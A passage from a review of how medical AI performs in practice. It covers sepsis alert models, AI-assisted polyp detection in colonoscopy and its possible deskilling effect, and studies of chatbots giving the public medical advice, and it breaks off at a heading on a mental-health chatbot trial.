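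The second version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues report no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first order for cultures or antibiotics. That result means little, because they dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. When they stopped at the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

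The four health systems were already showing alerts to staff, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders count towards classifying the patient as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed since the new model was introduced, which is reassuring. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by testing the model while its scores were hidden from staff, and found an overall AUC in the same range.

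A more serious limitation is that, in the first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers a sensitivity of 60% to 42%, much as the Thai and Indian figures fell when ungradable photographs were counted. The loss matters less here because many of these patients were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to notice.

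It is hard to say how much local retraining contributed. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without retraining it, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four systems that had retrained it. Only a comparison of the model with and without retraining on the same patients could show how much difference retraining makes.

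### Why an AUC of 0.9 still brings false alarms

Most alerts are false mainly because sepsis is rare, as in the imaginary ward where 2% of patients were ill. At Michigan, the threshold that caught 60% of cases also flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, who outnumbered those with it by more than 20 to one. The alarm had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon (0.92 against 0.85), but a smaller share of its alerts were correct (20% against 26%) because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

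These figures also count each patient only once, while staff deal with scores that change all day. Suppose a patient triggers an alert on Monday, is well when a nurse checks, and develops sepsis on Friday. The alert was a false alarm on Monday, but researchers who check only whether it came before the sepsis would count it as correct.

Tuttle and colleagues analysed their data in two ways to show the difference. First they took one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score in the whole stay. This gave the AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every correct one. Then they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether a high score in the previous two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. This gave an average AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

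Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller fall with a similar method. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis within 12 hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The figure in Tuttle's study may be lower partly because it compares patients at the same hour of their stay and leaves out the first two hours, when many of the alerts occur.

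Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing them for several hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC of the alerts fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later correct one.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used records of 85,160 encounters at eight New York hospitals to estimate how much good different alarms would do when staff can respond to only a limited number of patients. A model with a higher AUC sometimes did less good. AUC measures how well a model ranks all patients, but a busy team can act only on those ranked near the top.

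### Whether patients benefited

The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised study of the first version at MetroHealth. Mitchell (2021), in *Epic's sepsis model has conflicting results*, reports that the study ran in an emergency department from August to December 2019. Doctors and pharmacists received the alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021).

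This result is compatible with the model's poor accuracy at Michigan. An alert can speed up treatment even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, especially if a pharmacist also sees it and can prepare the drug. The model may also have been more accurate at MetroHealth. Dutta and colleagues cite a later study, by two researchers from MetroHealth, in which the model's first version had an AUC of 0.77 in the emergency department of a hospital serving mainly poorer patients. The benefit may therefore not carry over to hospital wards, or to places where only doctors see the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

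Evidence that the alerts save lives is weaker. Dutta and colleagues describe a study by Cull and colleagues, which found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking out for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with recorded sepsis die. If staff also record 50 patients with mild sepsis, who all survive, the odds of death fall by 38%, from 20:80 to 20:130, without any lives being saved.

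Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure the second version's effect on deaths. Dutta and colleagues could not have measured it, because no clinician in their study saw the scores. Both teams call for studies of whether the second version helps patients.

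## Polyp detection in colonoscopy: positive trials, mixed results in routine use

The best evidence that the sepsis alarm helped patients came from one randomised study in one emergency department. Dozens of randomised trials have tested software that helps doctors find polyps during a colonoscopy, and together they show a clear benefit. But studies of this kind of software in routine use have often found a smaller benefit or none.

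In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. Growths on the lining are called polyps. The endoscopist removes adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists miss an adenoma either because they overlook it on the screen or because it never comes into view, for example when it lies behind a fold. AI software can help only with adenomas that appear on the screen. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it.

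Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention, and that about a quarter of endoscopists fall short of the recommended rate. But the evidence for this link comes largely from endoscopists working without AI. Those with high rates may be more careful in general, including with large or flat growths that are easy to misjudge. Software that raises the rate mainly by pointing out tiny adenomas may therefore prevent fewer cancers than the link suggests.

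### What the randomised trials found

The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. In some trials, patients had two colonoscopies in a row so that the second could reveal what the first had missed, and the share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that three leading products raised the detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms.

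Many of the additional adenomas were tiny. MIMS's *AI fails to improve colonoscopic detection of advanced neoplasias* (2023) reports that the software did not improve endoscopists' detection of advanced growths in a Spanish-led trial of 3,213 people with a positive stool test. Endoscopists also removed more harmless polyps when they used the software, 0.52 per colonoscopy compared with 0.34 without it, according to Medical Xpress (2023). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that current guidance makes no definitive recommendation for or against routine use, partly because the effect on later cancers and deaths is uncertain.

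### The same kind of software in routine use

*Artificial Intelligence-Aided Colonoscopy Does Not Increase Adenoma Detection Rate* (Levy, Bruckmayer and colleagues, 2022) compared the six months before and after a large Israeli hospital installed the AI product GI Genius in all its endoscopy rooms. The study covered 30 gastroenterologists and about 4,100 colonoscopies, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). Adenoma detection fell and procedures became shorter after the installation.

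Stanford's health system installed the same product in its largest outpatient unit for three months in 2022. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) compared the unit's results with its earlier ones and with those of five other units that did not have the software, and found no improvement. Endoscopists got standard training and small reminder signs, but nobody told them what the researchers expected to find. By contrast, *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* reports that three non-gastroenterologist doctors at a rural American centre found more adenomas after they began using such software.

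Some randomised trials have also been disappointing, including *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, from Germany, and *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, from seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes another, in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer.

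| Setting | Comparison | Detection rate without software | Detection rate with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli hospital | Before and after | 35.2% | 30.3% |
| Stanford outpatient unit | Before and after, with control units | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Rural American centre | Before and after | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| German private practices | Randomised | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Hospitals in Europe and Canada | Randomised | 37.7% | 38.4% |
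| Patients with Lynch syndrome | Randomised | 31% | 34% |

The Hospitalist reports that a trial focused on community practice also found no significant difference. But MDedge reports that the software increased detection in a pragmatic trial in 12 English hospitals, and *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Bräuner, Bielik and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase in a Danish trial.

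Wei, Fay and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy in Real-World Clinical Practice*) and Patel and colleagues have each published a meta-analysis of the non-randomised studies. *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) cites both as evidence that the benefit in practice is minimal or absent.

That conclusion is too strong, because most of these studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The three randomised trials in the table each had between 497 and 914 patients, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. All three results are compatible with a gain of 5 points. The Stanford analysis compared results with those from control units and adjusted for differences between patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 14% higher with the software, but the margin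 of error ran from 17% lower to 56% higher. The pooled randomised trials correspond to an increase in the odds of about 39%, well inside that range.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because the patients may change. In the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, if the share of older patients in a clinic fell from 60% to 40%, its detection rate would drop from about 27% to 23% even if its endoscopists worked as before. That drop would cancel out a real gain of 4 points from new software.

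The same weakness can make software look better than it is. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of more than 3 million colonoscopies from 2015–2019 and 2022–2025. The analysis linked AI to better detection and fewer later cancers. It matched patients on age and other characteristics, but endoscopes, training and quality targets may also have improved between the two periods.

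The most informative study of routine use comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former members of the American armed forces. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 facilities randomly selected to receive GI Genius with 97 that did not have it, covering 816 endoscopists and about 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 points between the two changes. This is a clear benefit, but smaller than the 8 points in the pooled trials.

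### Possible reasons for the gap

Part of the difference is that endoscopists did not always turn the software on. The veterans' study measured the effect of having it available. It did not record when endoscopists used it, but about three quarters of the 124 who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If endoscopists used it in 80% of all colonoscopies, and having it available made no difference in the rest, the gain when it was on would be about 6 points. But at Stanford, endoscopists used the software in 97% of colonoscopies, so lack of use cannot explain the result there.

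The Stanford endoscopists could still have ignored the software's boxes. Watkins and colleagues surveyed them and found that 17 of 21 trusted the software to detect polyps on the screen. After learning the results, 7 of 21 thought the box might have appeared so often that people ignored it. Rex reports in *Another real-world U.S. trial of computer-aided detection fails to impress* that 82% of users at another American centre thought there were too many false alarms. Half of the endoscopists surveyed in the veterans' study made the same complaint, but detection still rose there.

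Endoscopists may also have looked at the boxes but become less thorough in exposing the bowel lining, because they expected the software to catch whatever they missed. Six of the 21 at Stanford thought this might have happened. If so, the software would have found additional polyps in the lining that was exposed, while others stayed hidden behind folds. The shorter procedures in Israel fit this explanation, though procedure times did not change at Stanford. The endoscopists' own impressions are unreliable, since 9 of the 21 believed before seeing the results that the software had improved their overall performance.

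Endoscopists in the randomised trials knew when the software was on because they had to see the boxes it drew. People often work more carefully when observed, but this would not bias the comparison if they took equal care with and without the software. Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that endoscopists, knowing what the researchers hoped to find, may have inspected the lining more carefully with the software on. This could have inflated the benefit, although it is hard to prove. Extra care is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the veterans' study found a gain in ordinary work, with no significant change in how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the tube.

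The endoscopists in a trial are also a sample, usually a very small one. The German trial had 914 patients but only 10 endoscopists. Watkins and colleagues point out that many endoscopists in the favourable trials were experienced and had helped write the studies. They may use new software more skilfully or try harder to make it work. Adding patients does not solve this problem if the same few endoscopists examine them all.

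The effect might also depend on the endoscopist's experience. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after they used the software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. It rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the seven who had performed no more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, but fell from 28.3% to 26.7% among the six with more experience, a change that could be due to chance. The much larger veterans' study found that the effect did not vary with years of experience, though it may have included few endoscopists as new to the work as some of the Norwegians.

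Differences between patients probably explain less. Some trials admitted only people having screening or follow-up colonoscopies. *Computer-aided detection improves adenomas per colonoscopy*, an American trial, for example, excluded anyone whose colonoscopy was meant to investigate symptoms. But the Stanford analysis was also limited to screening and follow-up colonoscopies, which made up more than 94% of those in the German trial, and neither study found a clear benefit.

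Another suggested explanation is that good endoscopists have little room to improve. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a significant gain only among patients with a positive stool test, and that gain came from tiny adenomas. Yet the Stanford endoscopists whose earlier detection rates were lowest did not clearly improve either. In the veterans' study, detection rose by a similar amount among endoscopists at every level, even those who were already finding adenomas in more than 65% of patients, although Dominitz had expected the weaker endoscopists to gain most.

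### Detection without the software after staff had grown used to it

All these comparisons depend on endoscopists performing the same without the software as they did before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues tested this at four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on the days without AI in the three months afterwards. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

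Before the centres introduced the software, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) to 22.4% on days without AI, and was 25.3% on days with it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists came to rely on the software and became less focused and motivated when it was off.

A short randomised trial could not have revealed this. It compares examinations with and without AI by the same endoscopists over the same period, so any loss of skill or attention also affects the control group. A trial run only in the later months in Poland would have found that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than detection in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues therefore argue that some of the benefit in the published trials may come from worse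 performance in their control groups. The veterans' study avoids this problem because its control facilities did not have the software, and it still found a benefit.

A change in workload or in the patients examined could also explain the Polish figures. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced the software to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The results would be the same if hurried examinations, or patients with fewer adenomas, had reduced detection from 28.4% to 22.4% regardless of the endoscopist's skill, and AI had then raised it to 25.3%.

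Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The two centres with the highest earlier rates had the largest falls, perhaps partly because those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The study did not include centres that never used the software, which could have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

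The Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. After the researchers removed the AI software, experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.3% before they had used it. Given the margin of error, a moderate loss of about 5 percentage points remains possible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. Any loss of attention might fade once people stop expecting help.

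*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of such a loss from medical AI only in the Polish study. Dominitz compares the software to a car's reversing camera, which may make drivers worse at reversing without it but may also prevent accidents. A clinic that always has the software might therefore do better overall even if its endoscopists lost some skill at spotting polyps. The clinic would still need them to expose the lining and notice growths the software misses.

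## Chatbots that give the public medical advice

In a hospital, a nurse, radiologist or endoscopist uses the software on the patient's behalf, but people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms decide for themselves what to tell it and what to do with the answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

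A chatbot can do very well on its own and still be of little use to the people who consult it. Researchers have tested the AI model alone on medical cases, recruited people to work through cases with a chatbot's help, and studied patients with symptoms of their own.

### The same ten cases, with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten invented cases to test models and people. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

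The team first gave the full text of each case to three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It then recruited 1,298 UK adults through a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to imagine the case was happening to them at home. It randomly assigned them to use one of the three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

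| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

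When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models did much worse at naming conditions and somewhat worse at choosing a course of action.

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users. It was clearly better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (margin of error 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users succeeded in a third of cases, the control group succeeded in about 47%. In the paper's abstract, Bean and colleagues describe the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both tasks, which understates how badly they did at naming conditions. On their website, they write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The study supports this for naming a condition but not for deciding where to seek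 help, which matters more for a patient's health.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for every relevant condition probably listed more, which gave it more chances to be right.

### Where the correct answers got lost

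The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% of cases when given the full text. Participants included at most about half of those correct suggestions in their final answers. It was therefore more common for a participant to leave out a relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned than for the chatbot not to mention one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Two participants with the same case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding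 around the brain, and a doctor would have asked about it. Bean and colleagues present this as a model reacting inconsistently to similar messages, but only one message mentioned the sudden onset.

Doctors do not expect patients to know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis.

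Participants also had trouble recognising a correct suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such chatbots for medical purposes, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

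### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores on a topic poorly predicted how participants did on the matching case. In several instances a model scored above 80% and its users below 20%. Some cases had as few as 6 matching questions, which made the models' scores imprecise and would by itself weaken any correlation.

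Exam results may not hold for the public mainly because an exam question removes the difficult part of the task. The question writer has already chosen the relevant details and put them in medical language, and nobody has to understand the answer or act on it. Exams also no longer distinguish well between models. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports MedQA scores of 92% to 99% for four recent models.

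Simulated patients can be a poor guide to how well people will do with a chatbot. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and claim no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, much better than the human participants. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. People did no better on the cases in which the simulated patients named a relevant condition most often. A language model playing a patient has the whole case in front of it and writes clearly, so it seldom makes the mistakes that people make.

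Tests without people can also be too harsh. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test a version of ChatGPT made for health questions. According to *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test, which made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Their objection is reasonable, but they did not test ChatGPT Health. They gave five newer models both exam-style prompts and messages written as a patient might write them.

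### What the benchmarks ask about

A benchmark can also mislead because it contains the wrong mix of questions. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) classified 18,707 health questions from six public benchmarks. Only 4.6% of the questions explicitly concerned people over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Fewer than 0.7% involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts, a serious gap for chatbots that people use for emotional support. About 92% consisted of a single message.

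The largest mismatch was in chronic disease. Of the questions, 5.5% were about managing a long-term condition, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. A model that answered 70% of questions about chronic disease well and 95% of all others would score 93.6% on a benchmark where 5.5% of the questions were about chronic disease, and 85.3% on one where 39% were.

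Visits to a doctor are an imperfect standard, however, because people may ask a chatbot about other things. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) sorted 15,555 real ChatGPT health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Questions about managing a condition, including some about short illnesses, made up 12% to 16%. General health information made up 28% to 49%, and questions about symptoms 15% to 18%. The two studies used different categories, but the benchmarks look closer to this mix than to the mix of visits to a doctor. With 14% of questions about chronic disease, the imaginary model would score 91.5%.

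Developers could correct for a benchmark's mix of questions by reweighting the results, if it has enough questions of each kind. Reweighting would not have predicted the Oxford result, because the models and the people in that study worked on the same ten cases.

### Would the Oxford result hold for real patients?

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* quotes Rebecca Payne, a family doctor on the study team, as telling patients that "asking a large language model about their symptoms can be dangerous". But the study included no patients, so its result may not hold for them.

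The study's participants had only a page of text to go on, whereas a real patient can answer questions the text does not cover, such as whether it hurts to press on a certain spot. This helps a chatbot that asks questions but not someone reading a website, so the study may understate what chatbots can do. But participants could copy from a clear description, while patients have to find words for what they feel, perhaps in pain or at night, which would make real conversations worse.

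Participants were paid £2.25, and a wrong answer did them no harm. Some probably made little effort, which would lower the scores in every group. Low effort would bias the comparison against chatbots only if a useful conversation takes more effort than a search, which seems likely. Fear could make a real patient more thorough, or more willing to accept the first reassuring reply.

The researchers also decided who would use a chatbot. People who choose to use one probably have more experience with it, and may turn to it for problems that a search did not solve. Both differences would make chatbots more useful in practice than in the study. The cases were also common conditions that many in the control group may have recognised. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for rare ones.

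The models date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Even if a model had perfect knowledge, the share of users naming a relevant condition would rise only from 34.5% to about 36% if information were still lost at the same rate. A newer model could do much better only by asking better questions or making its answers easier to use. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so the best evidence comes from studies with a different design.

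### Patients with symptoms of their own

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot does better when it leads the conversation. Google, where the work was done, invited American users of its Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms, without pay, between June 2025 and April 2026. The study randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version, like an ordinary chatbot, left users to volunteer information. The others interviewed users before settling on a diagnosis, some with the standard questions that doctors learn and some with questions the model chose.

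On average, the versions of the chatbot that interviewed people were about 28% more accurate than the ordinary one. Their five best guesses included the diagnosis the person had received from a clinician in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own. This fits the Oxford finding that people's first messages often leave out something important, and suggests that asking them questions could help.

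Breda and colleagues say their study addresses the fall in accuracy from 94.9% to 34.5% that the Oxford team found. But the 34.5% was based on what participants wrote down at the end, while SymptomAI's accuracy was based on what the chatbot suggested. The comparable Oxford figure is 66% to 73%, the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. SymptomAI's overall accuracy of about 78% is not far above that, and SymptomAI had five guesses, while the Oxford chatbots made about two. Breda and colleagues did not test whether users picked out the right suggestion, which is the step where the Oxford participants lost the most accuracy.

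The accuracy figures also come from a small part of the sample. Google enrolled 40,000 people, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 of those reported a diagnosis. Some already had the diagnosis when they described their symptoms, which probably made the chatbot's task easier. If long interviews caused more people to give up, the figures for those who finished would also make the interviewing versions look more accurate than they are. But accuracy was 72.6% among 1,509 people from a general survey panel, so the result does not seem limited to Fitbit users.

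Another Google chatbot, AMIE, interviewed patients at a Boston clinic a few days before their appointments. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of 98 patients (90%). The first diagnosis listed was correct for 55 (56%).

These patients were narrowly selected. The clinic had 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation. They had to have a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency, speak English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone. The study excluded pregnancy and mental-health problems. It also raised the payment from $25 to $50 when recruitment was slow. A doctor supervised every conversation live and never had to stop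 one, though Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six.

The 90% figure may be too high because the patient's doctor received AMIE's list before the appointment, and the list could have influenced the doctor's diagnosis. The same problem affected the sepsis alarms. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the rest.

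### A chatbot offered to everyone who books an appointment

Only a trial in ordinary practice can show how many patients use a chatbot and what difference it makes to their care. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online, the hospital's system randomly offered half of them a chatbot to use before the visit. The analysis covers 11,666 visits.

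Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they were offered it. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. The researchers analysed 1,192 messages from 956 visits, so in at least three quarters of these visits the patient sent a single message. That leaves no room for an interview like SymptomAI's, and a patient who omits something important from the first message will probably not send another.

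Even so, offering the chatbot affected treatment. Without the offer, doctors prescribed medicine at 87% of visits and ordered a diagnostic test at 23%. The offer lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the share with a test by 2.7 points. This was consistent with the chatbot's advice, which attached a warning to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

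If the offer changed nothing for patients who ignored it, the whole effect came from the 17% who used the chatbot. Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a fall of about 27 points among them. The effect might be smaller or larger among the other patients if a hospital persuaded them to use it.

The effect was also concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and prescriptions fell most among those who prescribed heavily. China has a well-documented problem with unnecessary prescriptions, so a chatbot that warns against medicines may do some good there. In a country where doctors prescribe sparingly, the same warnings could change little or put patients off drugs they need. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they measured only whether patients returned to the hospital within two weeks. All these patients had already decided to see a doctor,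 so the trial could not test whether a chatbot helps people make that decision.

### Conversations from ordinary use

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so outside any study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed such conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users to donate their complete chat histories, which went as far back as December 2022. The users wrote most of these messages before they had heard of the study, so it could hardly have influenced what they wrote.

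An AI model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and classed 21% to 26% of the health conversations in each country as high-risk. The share was 8% to 12% for general information but 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition. Common faults included wrong or harmful advice and failing to refer the person to a doctor.

When the rating model was also given what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, it gave a high-risk rating to about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe without that information. Advice on lifting weights, for example, may be harmless for most people but dangerous after an operation. Benchmarks made up of isolated questions cannot detect risks that depend on a user's history. But giving the rating model a list of someone's health problems may also have biased it towards high-risk ratings.

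An AI model judged the risk in these figures, and the main check on its ratings was one author reading 128 conversations already labelled high-risk. The people who donated their conversations were paid volunteers from a website for online work, mostly young men in India and Pakistan, and people with embarrassing or distressing conversations may have declined to share them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors rather than an AI model graded four chatbots' answers to 222 questions. They found 22% to 43% of answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, but only 5% to 13% unsafe.

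The share of high-risk conversations rose in all four countries from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may come from the scoring. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so longer conversations were more likely to be rated high-risk, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations. If one reply in 20 is risky, a conversation with two replies has a 10% chance of containing a risky one, and a conversation with eight has a 34% chance. People may also have begun to ask harder questions as they came to trust ChatGPT more.

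The donated histories do not show what people would have read or done without ChatGPT, or whether they followed its advice. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of chatbots for symptom assessment had mostly asked people what they intended to do, and had rarely observed whether they followed the advice or went to a doctor.

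## Mental-health chatbots: recruited participants and the people who come on their own

Recovery from depression usually takes weeks, so a mental-health chatbot does little for people who try it only once. In trials, researchers choose the participants, remind them to use the chatbot and watch for emergencies. Outside trials, nobody screens the users, and many of them talk about their problems to ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

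### The Therabot trial

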